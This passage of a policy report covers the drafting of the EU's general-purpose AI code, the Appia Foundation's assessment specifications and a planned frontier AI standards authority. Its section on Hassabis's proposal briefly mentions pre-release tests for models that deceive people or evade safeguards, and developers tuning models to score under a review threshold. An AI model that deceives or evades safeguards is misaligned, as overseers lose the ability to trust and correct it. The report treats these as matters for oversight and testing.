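The list of risks shrank from six to four. The chairs mostly regrouped one of the two missing risks, automated AI research, by moving it into "loss of human oversight" in the second draft. In the third draft, they changed that label back to "loss of control" after stakeholders told them the original was clearer. This change was small, but the chairs directly credited it to comments.

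A larger loss came in the third draft, when the chairs moved discrimination to a second list of risks that providers consider when deciding what else to assess. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), an analysis by a Dutch AI policy group, confirms that the final text names only the other four. If a model systematically gave worse answers about older workers, the code would therefore not automatically require its provider to assess that problem as a systemic risk.

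*Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found that Google and Microsoft had each sent EU member states papers arguing in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become optional. Civil society groups opposed the change in an open letter, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern", but discrimination stayed off the main list.

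The chairs' reason was legal. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and they concluded that other parts of the Act and laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation dealt better with some serious risks. This argument is reasonable, since a simple model can discriminate as badly as an advanced one.

### Why a match does not prove influence

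The discrimination change fits the companies' request in both content and timing. The identical wording shows that Google and Microsoft used a common text, perhaps from a trade association, but not that the chairs acted on it. The chairs could have reached the same result from the legal definition. But that definition already applied when they included discrimination in two earlier drafts, so it doesn't by itself explain why they changed their minds between December and March. Comments from industry are a plausible part of the explanation.

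Matches are also easy to find when a lobbyist asks for many things. The industry paper in the German register asked the chairs to remove six-monthly reviews of whether companies were following their own safety frameworks, and the chairs did so. It also asked them to confine risk assessment to the model itself and leave out the products built on it. But signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that they should consider the software into which others may integrate a model, where this is reasonably foreseeable, so counting only the first request would overstate the paper's success.

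The chairs' notes provide better evidence than matching, because the chairs often state which concern prompted a change. On external evaluation, they identify providers as the source of several objections. However, they usually group academics with other "stakeholders", so it is hard to tell whether university researchers specifically had any effect. The notes also rely on the chairs' own account of their reasons. Checking that account would require the written submissions, records of the private meetings and the date of each change.

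Comments clearly changed the code, but it is much less clear whose comments had the most influence. The evidence is weakest for the last round. More than three months passed between the end of written comments in March and publication in July, and participants had no further public draft to comment on. The chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" in their statement on the final chapter but did not say what these were.

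### Complaints about access and time

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs in addition to the meetings open to everyone. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the invited organisations.

Other participants had far less opportunity to speak. They submitted questions through an online tool and voted for one another's, and the AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, said participants could respond to speakers only with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but did not receive one, so she wrote down the names on screen and looked them up to find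 allies.

The timetable also helped providers. In January 2025 their workshops took place in the week after the deadline for written comments on the second draft, so providers could raise objections with the chairs in person after other participants had submitted their final written comments on it.

The European Commission defended the workshops by saying that providers are the code's main addressees under Article 56 of the Act and needed to discuss it directly with the chairs. Providers would have to carry out the measures, which justifies consulting them closely but doesn't explain why the other participants couldn't see what they said. The Commission had promised transparency about these discussions, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that nobody sent them the minutes.

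The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) said that the chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream companies to extra workshops. Van der Geest said the civil society workshop came too late, because the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. By then, providers were on their fourth round of workshops.

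Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the plenary, but the process had no votes, so being in the majority gave the other stakeholders little advantage. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a compromise in which the Commission included civil society, though the Act did not require it, and gave providers direct access in return.

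Complaints about time came mainly from small organisations. The European Writers' Council told the Commission that the "rushed procedure" was highly inappropriate. Some participants had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document they wanted to discuss, and the third draft arrived almost a month late without notice. A charity with one person following the code would have struggled to read the draft, consult its members and comment within 19 days.

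The chairs largely accepted that they had too little time. They wrote in the second draft that they had focused on clarifications because little time had passed since the first round of feedback, and that a passage might be unchanged only because they had not reached it. They pointed to the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 for a final code. The code missed that date by ten weeks, and the AI Office did not use the delay for another round of written comments.

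The organisations that helped run the process also drew criticism. The Commission had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS to support the AI Office. Their work included preparing meetings and, according to insiders, summarising written comments for the drafters. Wavestone was a Microsoft partner, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants' own interests. In June, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the two campaign groups would take the matter to the European Ombudsman. The Commission had not answered the groups' questions when they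 published their investigation.

Lobbying continued outside the formal process. Euronews reported in April 2025 that the US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code. At the end of June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) alleged that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access in the final stage. This was an opinion article, and Oueslati had campaigned for stricter external testing. The allegation is hard to check because there was no public fourth draft.

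### Who signed and who refused

Providers could refuse to sign the code, which gave them leverage that consumer groups and other participants lacked. Meta's chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies stayed out, so the drafters had to offer them enough to get their signatures.

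The Commission and the AI Board approved the code in August 2025, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025), an article by a network of disability service providers. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories:

- Among the largest US companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed.
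- European signatories included Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs.
- xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.
- Meta had refused. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, were also missing from the list.

Meta's absence from the signatories suggests that the chairs did not give companies everything they demanded. It also shows the limit of a voluntary code, since companies can decline to sign it. Meta still has to obey the AI Act. It can choose its own way of complying, but it has to convince the AI Office that its method is good enough.

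### How the code works in enforcement

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes enforcement as starting in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for those already on the market. No enforcement case against a provider appears to be public as of early December 2026, so the code's value as a defence is still untested.

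The AI Office assesses signatories mainly against the code. If a signatory releases a more capable model without external evaluation, for example, the AI Office can ask which exemption applied and what evidence supports it. A provider that follows the code can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves its compliance in another way, but the AI Office can still conclude that it has broken the Act.

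The signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. The group can help when a clause is unclear, but *Hydrolevel* showed how much influence people can gain by interpreting a text after it is published. The civil society groups that commented on the drafts are not signatories and have no comparable role. Having the AI Office as chair is a safeguard that ASME lacked, provided the office's staff have the expertise to challenge what companies tell them.

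The chairs doubted that the Commission had enough technical staff. In their July 2025 statement, they supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and urged it to pay much more for technical talent. They also asked for regular reviews of the safety and security chapter, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic risk rules, but they warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

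### The Ombudsman's inquiry into the code

On 19 February 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's handling of the code, separate from her inquiry into the standards committees. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* (2026), where "guidelines" means the code, makes clear that the alleged discrepancy is between the code and the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026) instead describes discrepancies between the code and guidelines on the Act.

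The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy that general-purpose models consume, including during development. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems to exempt providers from this requirement in certain circumstances. The Commission had answered that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it.

If the Commission is right, nobody can easily correct a single faulty clause. Participants had no vote on it, and the Commission must accept or reject the whole code. Harmonised standards are easier to correct because they have a formal objection procedure.

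The Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain this position and to address the energy rules. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act, a binding Commission decision that would give the code general validity across the EU. She requested a first meeting by 20 March 2026. She did not appear to have published a decision by early December.

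## The Appia Foundation and its tiers of membership

The Appia Foundation is a consortium of companies that plans to write detailed criteria for checking AI systems against existing laws and standards. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source software projects, launched it on 17 June 2026 with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Appia's members will write the specifications, whereas independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice. A member's influence probably depends on whether it joins as a steering, general or contributor member.

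### From a broad standard to a check

A standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to manage the risks of its AI systems, but leaves assessors a lot of discretion in judging whether it has done so. The Linux Foundation (2026) says Appia will reduce that discretion with two layers of specifications. "Requirements and Guidance" will state what an organisation has to do, and "Assessment Enablement" will explain how to evaluate it. The specifications are divided into modules, and a company uses only those that fit its role and the parts of a system it controls. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* reports that one group has worked on the EU AI Act from the start.

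According to *Google, Microsoft offer specs to help you prove your AI is behaving* (Cooter, 2026), Appia reserves the word "standards" for the work of recognised bodies such as ISO and IEC and does not use it for these texts, though some of its criteria may become standards later. The texts would probably already count as standards under OMB's broad definition, which includes test methods.

Appia's work is less clerical than the label may suggest. Like JTC 21's drafters, its members must choose between requiring a procedure and setting a limit, such as how much more often a hiring program may reject older applicants. NIST's outline and EN 18286 don't set such limits, so Appia's working groups could end up setting them.

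The Appia Foundation describes conformity with its criteria as a technical result whose legal effect depends on the applicable law. Meeting the criteria will not make a system legal, and in the EU it gives no presumption of conformity with legal requirements. But customers could require it in contracts, and insurers could offer better terms to companies that meet the criteria. Appia's steering committee has yet to decide whether the foundation will develop or own certification schemes based on them.

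### How evidence could pass along a hiring tool's supply chain

Several organisations usually contribute to a hiring tool. In Clubic's example, one company develops a language model, a second adapts it to evaluate candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's personnel systems, and the employer's own staff configure it. Appia wants these organisations to pass evidence down the chain, which it calls "evidence pass-through". If the model developer has shown that its part meets the relevant criteria, the others can rely on that evidence instead of repeating the work.

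Suppose the developer tests whether its model rates the same CV differently when only the applicant's age changes. The model scores older applicants lower by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), and the criteria allow a gap of that size. An assessor confirms the result. The firm that builds the hiring tool receives this evidence and does not repeat the test. The firm shows only that its own software keeps proper logs and lets a recruiter overrule a rating. The employer receives both sets of evidence and chooses the pass mark.

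Raising the pass mark can make the same bias much more harmful. If the ratings of both age groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a pass mark that admits half of the younger applicants admits about 42 per cent of equally qualified older ones, making the older applicants 16 per cent less likely to pass. If the employer raises the mark until only 10 per cent of younger applicants pass, about 7 per cent of older ones do, making them 31 per cent less likely to pass. The model is the same and everyone's evidence is accurate, but nobody has tested the finished tool at the employer's pass mark.

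Evidence can also go out of date when a model changes. If the second company trains the model further on an employer's past hiring decisions, the developer's test covers only the earlier version. The hiring firm would need a rule specifying which changes require a new test.

Appia says each party remains accountable for its own role and use of the system. US employment law is stricter towards the employer. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, warns that vendor contracts, audits and bias reports do not transfer the employer's responsibility for a hiring decision. In Europe, CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes dividing duties between independent firms as a general difficulty in regulating AI. The AI Act recognises this difficulty for high-risk systems.

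A rejected applicant may therefore have a claim against the employer, which is likely to know least about the model. The employer can cite the evidence it received, and the developer can cite a test it passed. Nemko Digital (2026), the AI arm of one of Appia's founding members, says the specifications will define who is responsible for what. The specifications could prevent much of this problem by requiring whoever configures the finished tool to test it as a whole, but that would reduce the savings that make pass-through attractive.

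### The founders and who is absent

Appia groups its founders by their place in the supply chain:

| Type of organisation | Founding members | Likely benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of models, platforms and chips | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | One set of evidence for many customers |
| Industrial and other companies that use AI | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens | Cheaper checks on suppliers and their own products |
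| Companies that test, assess or certify AI | Naaia, Nemko | More demand for assessments and compliance tools |
| Insurance | Armilla AI | Better information for pricing AI risks |

The founding group is more varied than one made up only of AI developers. Siemens may want stricter evidence from a model supplier than OpenAI would like to provide, and an insurer loses money if weak criteria make a dangerous system look safe. But every founder is a business with a commercial interest in AI assessment. The founders include no consumer groups, unions, universities, charities or public authorities, and Anthropic, Amazon and Meta are also absent.

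Craig Shank, Appia's executive director, said at the launch that AI systems make decisions about people's loans, jobs and children's schools, and that those people deserve criteria that "hold up to scrutiny". None of Appia's founders represents those people. Appia plans an advisory board to bring in academics, governments and civil society, but its description of the board includes no vote and no requirement that Appia respond to the board's advice.

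Shank's career shows how hard it can be to classify people by the interests they represent. An OECD profile, *Craig Shank*, lists Shank under civil society but also mentions 16 years at Microsoft, ending in a vice-president's post in standards. Such experience is useful for running a standards project, but it would make Shank hard to place in either of the two counts of JTC 21's experts.

Appia tells prospective members on its website that the next few months will shape AI conformity for years. If the advisory board starts work after those months, questions such as who tests the finished hiring tool may already be settled.

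### What C2PA's rules suggest about the tiers

Appia does not appear to have published its charter, fees or voting rules. The best available comparison is the charter of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a similar consortium that writes specifications for recording where images, videos and other media came from. Appia's members may have agreed to different terms.

Both consortia belong to the Joint Development Foundation (JDF), a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation's family of projects. JDF offers founders a ready-made legal structure and standard contracts, so they don't have to set up their own company. Each project is a separate "series" within one JDF company, with its own members, scope and governance. JDF mainly checks that projects respect its nonprofit status and policies. A new project needs only two steering committee members' signatures to begin.

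The three tiers seem to come from the Joint Development Foundation (JDF) template, since JDF's *Project Charter* for another project uses the same wording. The template still lets founders choose whether to charge fees, how to fill the steering committee and how to license patents. The fees in this table come from an earlier version of C2PA's charter, and C2PA may have changed them since.

| C2PA rule | Steering member | General member | Contributor |
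|---|---|---|---|
| How to join | By invitation | By application | Open |
| Annual fee | $27,000 | $5,000 | None |
| Working groups | All | All | Those the steering committee opens to them |
| Formal votes in working groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place on the steering committee | Yes | No | No |
| Members in November 2026 | 11 | 37 | Several hundred |

The invitation rule comes from an introduction by C2PA (2025), and the numbers come from the list in C2PA's *Membership*. Members in the two paid tiers must also join the Linux Foundation, which can add to the cost.

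Appia describes its tiers similarly. General members shape the direction of all its work, while contributors join particular workstreams. It says membership is open in those two tiers and does not mention the steering tier, so a company probably can't get a steering seat just by applying.

The free tier is an advantage for a small charity, which MLCommons would charge as much as a company of the same size. But a C2PA contributor has no vote and can only try to persuade others. Some public-interest organisations are more than contributors. The BBC sits on C2PA's steering committee, and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, is a general member.

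### How a specification wins approval

Under the earlier charter, published by the Joint Development Foundation, any participant in a working group, including a contributor, can submit a first draft. The group decides whether to adopt the draft as the basis for further work, edits it and approves the result. The steering committee must then approve the text too, so it can reject one that general members voted for in the working group.

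Both levels try to reach consensus before they vote. The Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), which contains C2PA's newer charter, treats consensus much as ISO does, with the chair judging whether it exists. Without consensus, a proposal needs the support of at least 75 per cent of active voting members. Members count as active if they have taken part in at least one meeting or decision within the last three months.

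The percentage applies to all active members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If all 11 of C2PA's steering members are active, a proposal needs nine votes, because eight would be only 73 per cent. Any three members can therefore block it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI hold three of the 11 seats. If Appia's steering committee had the same size and rules, those three companies could together block a strict test that everyone else supported, but they would need six more votes to pass a weak one.

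The charter gives each company and its affiliates one shared membership vote, however many people they send. This prevents a multinational from gaining extra votes through its subsidiaries. Some experts feared companies might do this in the national delegations to JTC 21.

#### Comments, secrecy and appeals

The approval steps in the earlier charter do not include a public review. A working group may ask outsiders for comments if its participants first agree and each outsider signs a contract. The contract licenses the outsider's contributions to the project and normally requires the outsider to keep unpublished drafts secret for five years. The project does not have to use the contributions.

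Other consortia offer more opportunity for public comment. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) set aside 60 days for public review of one specification before members voted on it, although commenters also had to sign an agreement. Appia promises to make its specifications publicly available, and its website has a form for questions and comments, but it has not announced a fixed comment period on drafts.

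C2PA's members also need approval from the steering committee or working group before they disclose unpublished project information. If Appia has the same rule, a charity that joins as a contributor could not tell the public without approval that a group had dropped a test for age bias. NIST's consortium restricts its members in a similar way.

The 2025 charter made it harder to appeal against steering committee decisions. The earlier charter did not limit who could appeal or on what grounds. Now only steering members may appeal, and only over procedural errors and within 30 days. The chairperson, who leads the committee, decides the appeal. A contributor whose objection nobody answered cannot appeal against the committee, whereas ANSI's rules give affected outsiders much stronger appeal rights.

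### Patents and the cost of using a specification

A member might own a patent on a testing method and persuade the consortium to require that method. JDF's template offers several ways to deal with this, including a royalty-free licence and the ISO/IEC policy, under which patent holders may charge reasonable fees. It also allows a working group to have no patent licence.

In the earlier charter, C2PA's technical group chose the royalty-free patent terms of the World Wide Web Consortium. Participants agree to license any patents that users cannot avoid infringing when they follow the specification. They can exclude a patent by giving written notice before the steering committee approves the text, which gives other participants a chance to remove the patented method. A company that leaves remains bound by the commitments it made before leaving.

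Appia does not appear to have published its choice of patent terms. It says its specifications will be free to use, but some will refer to ISO or other standards that readers may have to buy. Even if Appia charges nothing, the hiring firm could have to pay for those standards, an assessor and possibly a patent licence.

### The route to an ISO/IEC standard

JDF gives Appia a possible path to international recognition. According to the Linux Foundation's *Joint Development Foundation Adds a Path for Formal International Standardization* (2020), JTC 1 approved JDF that year as a body that could submit finished specifications for adoption. The first specification it submitted was OpenChain, which sets requirements for complying with open source licences. JDF had to show that no single company could dominate its process and that enough of the industry took part. Those conditions protect competitors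 from one another, but a group made up entirely of companies could meet them.

Fifteen organisations had this status by 2023, according to *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023), a presentation for JDF's projects. Newberry described the procedure as quicker than the usual ISO/IEC process, with JDF acting as go-between. ToIP's *Summary JTC1 PAS process within ISO*, written for another Linux Foundation project, lists 12 weeks for the ballot and eight for translation. Votes and consultations in the usual process take 38 weeks.

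Much of the time saved comes from skipping the stages in which countries normally rework the text. Under this procedure, ISO/IEC JTC 1 also guaranteed that the standard would not diverge from the submitted document without the submitter's consent. The adoption procedure in the 2026 Directives has since replaced this route, and it is unclear whether JDF's earlier approval carries over. C2PA's rules require the steering committee to approve any submission, so the companies with seats on it would decide which texts countries vote on.

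The WTO's six principles would matter at that point. Judged by Appia's public statements and, where those are silent, by C2PA's charter, the results are mixed:

| WTO principle | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No | Appia will publish finished specifications but has promised no public review of drafts |
| Openness | Partly | Any party with a direct and material interest may join C2PA, but the steering committee approves new members and votes cost money |
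| Impartiality and consensus | Partly | Each company has one vote, but no rule limits industry's share and appeal rights are narrow |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Too early to say | The members know the market, but there is no specification to judge |
| Coherence | Yes, in its plans | Appia intends to build on ISO/IEC and other standards instead of competing with them |
| Development dimension | No | Free membership helps, but Appia has announced no practical support for developing countries |

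C2PA's charter lists "balance" among its principles of due process, but unlike ANSI's requirements, its membership and voting rules do not limit how many seats any group can hold.

### The case for neutral ground, and the results so far

The founders argue that a shared body under the Linux Foundation can be neutral in a way that a single company's project could not. The *Techstrong.ai* article *Linux Foundation Launches Appia to Create Common AI Assessment Framework* likewise expects that a large vendor working alone would have written a framework to suit itself. This is probably right. Google would hesitate to have its models judged by OpenAI's private criteria, and Siemens would not want separate paperwork from every supplier.

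The body can be neutral between Google and OpenAI and still favour AI companies over the people their systems affect. Clubic points out that the main model providers regulated by the AI Act are among Appia's authors, but accepts that JDF offers neutral ground, with shared intellectual property and no single owner. But if all the developers prefer a lenient test for age bias, rules that treat them equally will not make it stricter. The industrial customers and the insurer are the members most likely to object, and whether they have steering seats could matter more than the number of contributors.

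Some founders can also promote the same position in several groups. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work with SC 42, NIST's consortium, C2PA's steering committee and several other groups. OpenAI is also planning a separate standards authority with Google and other frontier developers. It presents this as a way to make safety practices compatible across countries and supply chains. This involvement also fits Leiponen's finding that companies use outside consortia to prepare for formal committees. OpenAI could help write an Appia criterion and later argue for it in SC 42, where a consumer group might be seeing it for the first time.

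Speed is the founders' other main argument, but Appia has shown little evidence of it yet. In its launch article, Nemko promised a full white paper and detailed specifications in August 2026, followed by a webinar, a newsletter and events in the autumn. By early December, Appia did not appear to have published any specification or public draft. A delay of a few months is ordinary in standards work and would be welcome if the members were using it to consult more widely, but Appia has announced no such consultation.

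At least one company has joined since the launch. OPAQUE (2026), which sells technology for running AI on confidential data, announced its membership on 16 July. Its chief executive complained that business customers currently have to take large cloud companies' word for how an AI system behaved. Google and Microsoft are such companies, so OPAQUE may press for stronger evidence than they would choose. OPAQUE could also gain customers if the standards required that evidence, because it sells a product that provides it.

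On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026) took over TRACE, a specification from OPAQUE for tamper-resistant records of which software ran and which policies it followed. Such a record could help the employer check whether its hiring tool still uses the model that the developer tested. The Linux Foundation gave the technical work to the Coalition for Secure AI, so Appia will not develop TRACE.

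## The frontier developers' plan for their own standards authority

Google and OpenAI, two of Appia's founders, are also working with Anthropic to plan a separate standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would write standards for testing the most capable models before release, and it might run the tests itself. The three companies first wanted the federal government to supervise the body. When that plan stalled in the summer of 2026, they decided to go ahead alone, but the authority did not appear to have opened by early December.

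### The Frontier Model Forum

The three companies already had a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The first condition rules out charities, universities, consumer groups and most AI companies.

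The Forum publishes technical reports and short papers on subjects such as testing models for dangerous biological knowledge. Its members and several philanthropic partners also set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models, so a developer that discovers a new way around chatbots' safeguards can warn its rivals.

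All this depends on members' goodwill, because the Forum does not certify models and its papers describe good practice without binding anyone to it. If a member skipped a recommended test before releasing a chatbot, the others could complain, but the Forum has no published procedure for penalising that member.

### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published a much more ambitious plan. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American standards body that would test frontier models before their release. Hassabis suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers under federal supervision. Industry would pay most of the cost, since the work would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing.

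The body would first set the benchmark scores that make a model "frontier-class". Developers of such models would voluntarily share them for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would test how a model could contribute to cyberattacks or biological threats, and look for signs that it deceives people or evades its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that bear on national security. Once the tests proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

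Hassabis did not set a minimum review period, so a company that handed over its model three days before release would still be within the proposed "up to 30 days". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the proposal as asking for at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment.

The essay promises a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), envisaging an independent majority, with winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) alongside people from industry and government. He did not mention seats for consumers or workers. Eminent computer scientists could tell whether a test measures what it should, but they have no special claim to decide how much risk the public should accept.

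The developers would help write the first tests, so they would know a good deal about what their models had to pass. Once the body had built up enough expertise, it would write its own tests and keep them hidden, for the same reason that MLCommons hides AILuminate's official prompts.

Hassabis expected companies to want the "frontier" label because of its prestige. That seems likely for a company seeking investors or customers. But a developer that wanted to avoid the review could keep quiet about a model's abilities or train it to score just under the threshold, so the body would need a way to examine models whose developers had not submitted them.

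It could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories "if deemed necessary". Hassabis did not say who would decide this or what would happen to a company that refused.

### From federal oversight to a private body

The companies had commercial as well as safety reasons to want such a body. In June 2026 the government used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Axios reported that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch to avoid the same treatment. Published tests and a fixed review period would make releases much easier to plan.

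Hassabis's rivals received the idea well. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to Axios's *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before the public could use them. Amodei favoured a stronger body, similar to the agency that regulates American aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

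The Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. The new body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, but it was unclear who would fund it or what the SEC would do. Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An order the president had signed in June was much narrower. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) noted that it did not compel companies to share information about their latest models.

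Even if the president had signed the order, it probably could not have created an AI version of FINRA. Congress gave the SEC its powers over brokers by statute, and the president cannot create equivalent powers over AI developers without Congress. An order could have set up a voluntary body with official backing, but compulsory testing would have needed a new law or a creative use of an existing one, such as export control law.

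The companies' talks became public in September. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for developers to slow down and coordinate on testing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

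Most of the details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies would proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the companies had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible chief executives. The founders had not decided whether the authority would test models itself.

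By early December, none of the three companies appeared to have announced the authority's launch, charter, board or chief executive. In August, Hassabis had given up running Google's AI efforts and become DeepMind's chair. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that he would devote more time to policy, so the move may not have slowed the plan.

#### The White House accord

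On 29 September President Trump signed a separate, voluntary accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent board committee that receives the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards.

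Trump called the accord "morally binding", and KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) noted that the companies already did some of what they had agreed to. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the signatories, who would hire external auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

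The accord could make the authority more useful, because someone has to define what an auditor should check. But the companies will probably have chosen their first auditors before the authority can certify any. If the authority later sets a demanding test, it may have to reject firms that its founders have already hired.

### How closely the plan resembles FINRA

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Much of its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A broker that leaves FINRA therefore has to give up most of its business, whereas an AI developer could leave the planned authority and continue to sell its models.

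| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | Planned authority, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary at first; passing the tests later compulsory for US deployment | Lacks legal compulsion; admission rules not disclosed |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Not disclosed |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Independent majority | Not disclosed |
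| Approval of rules | The SEC approves most rules after public comment | Federal oversight, but no approval or comment procedure described | Lacks government approval; public comment not disclosed |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Exclusion of failing models from the US market once tests are compulsory; no fines described | Not disclosed |
| Appeals | An internal appeal, then the SEC, then a federal court | Not described | Lacks appeal to a government supervisor; internal appeals not disclosed |
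| Main activity | Writes rules for brokers and enforces them | Tests models before release | Writes standards and certifies auditors; in-house testing undecided |

Like FINRA, the planned authority would be a private body that an industry sets up to police itself, but none of the safeguards in the table is confirmed. The founders could still give independent directors a majority, publish drafts for comment and create an appeals panel, but they cannot give themselves a legal monopoly or a federal supervisor.

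Compulsory membership matters even more for AI than for brokers because there are few frontier developers. If the three founders each paid a third of the budget and one left after a bad test result, the authority would lose a third of its income, whereas FINRA would lose very little if an ordinary member left. The authority's staff would know about that risk when deciding whether to fail a founder's model.

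To reduce that pressure, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, recommends that companies commit both money and access to their models for several years in one agreement, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. Access should include models used only internally. At present, evaluators usually see a model at the developer's discretion and under a confidentiality agreement. A multi-year contract is probably the closest the authority can come to compulsory membership without a law, though it would eventually expire.

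The SEC's approval of rules protects outsiders as well as members. When FINRA proposes a rule, the SEC normally publishes it, takes comments and has 45 days to decide, which it can extend to as many as 240. That might be too slow for Hassabis's tests, which he wanted to update perhaps every quarter. A public enquiry as long as CEN and CENELEC's would take 12 of the quarter's 13 weeks. A supervisor could approve the method for choosing tests instead of each new version of the tests, so that staff could react to a new kind of attack.

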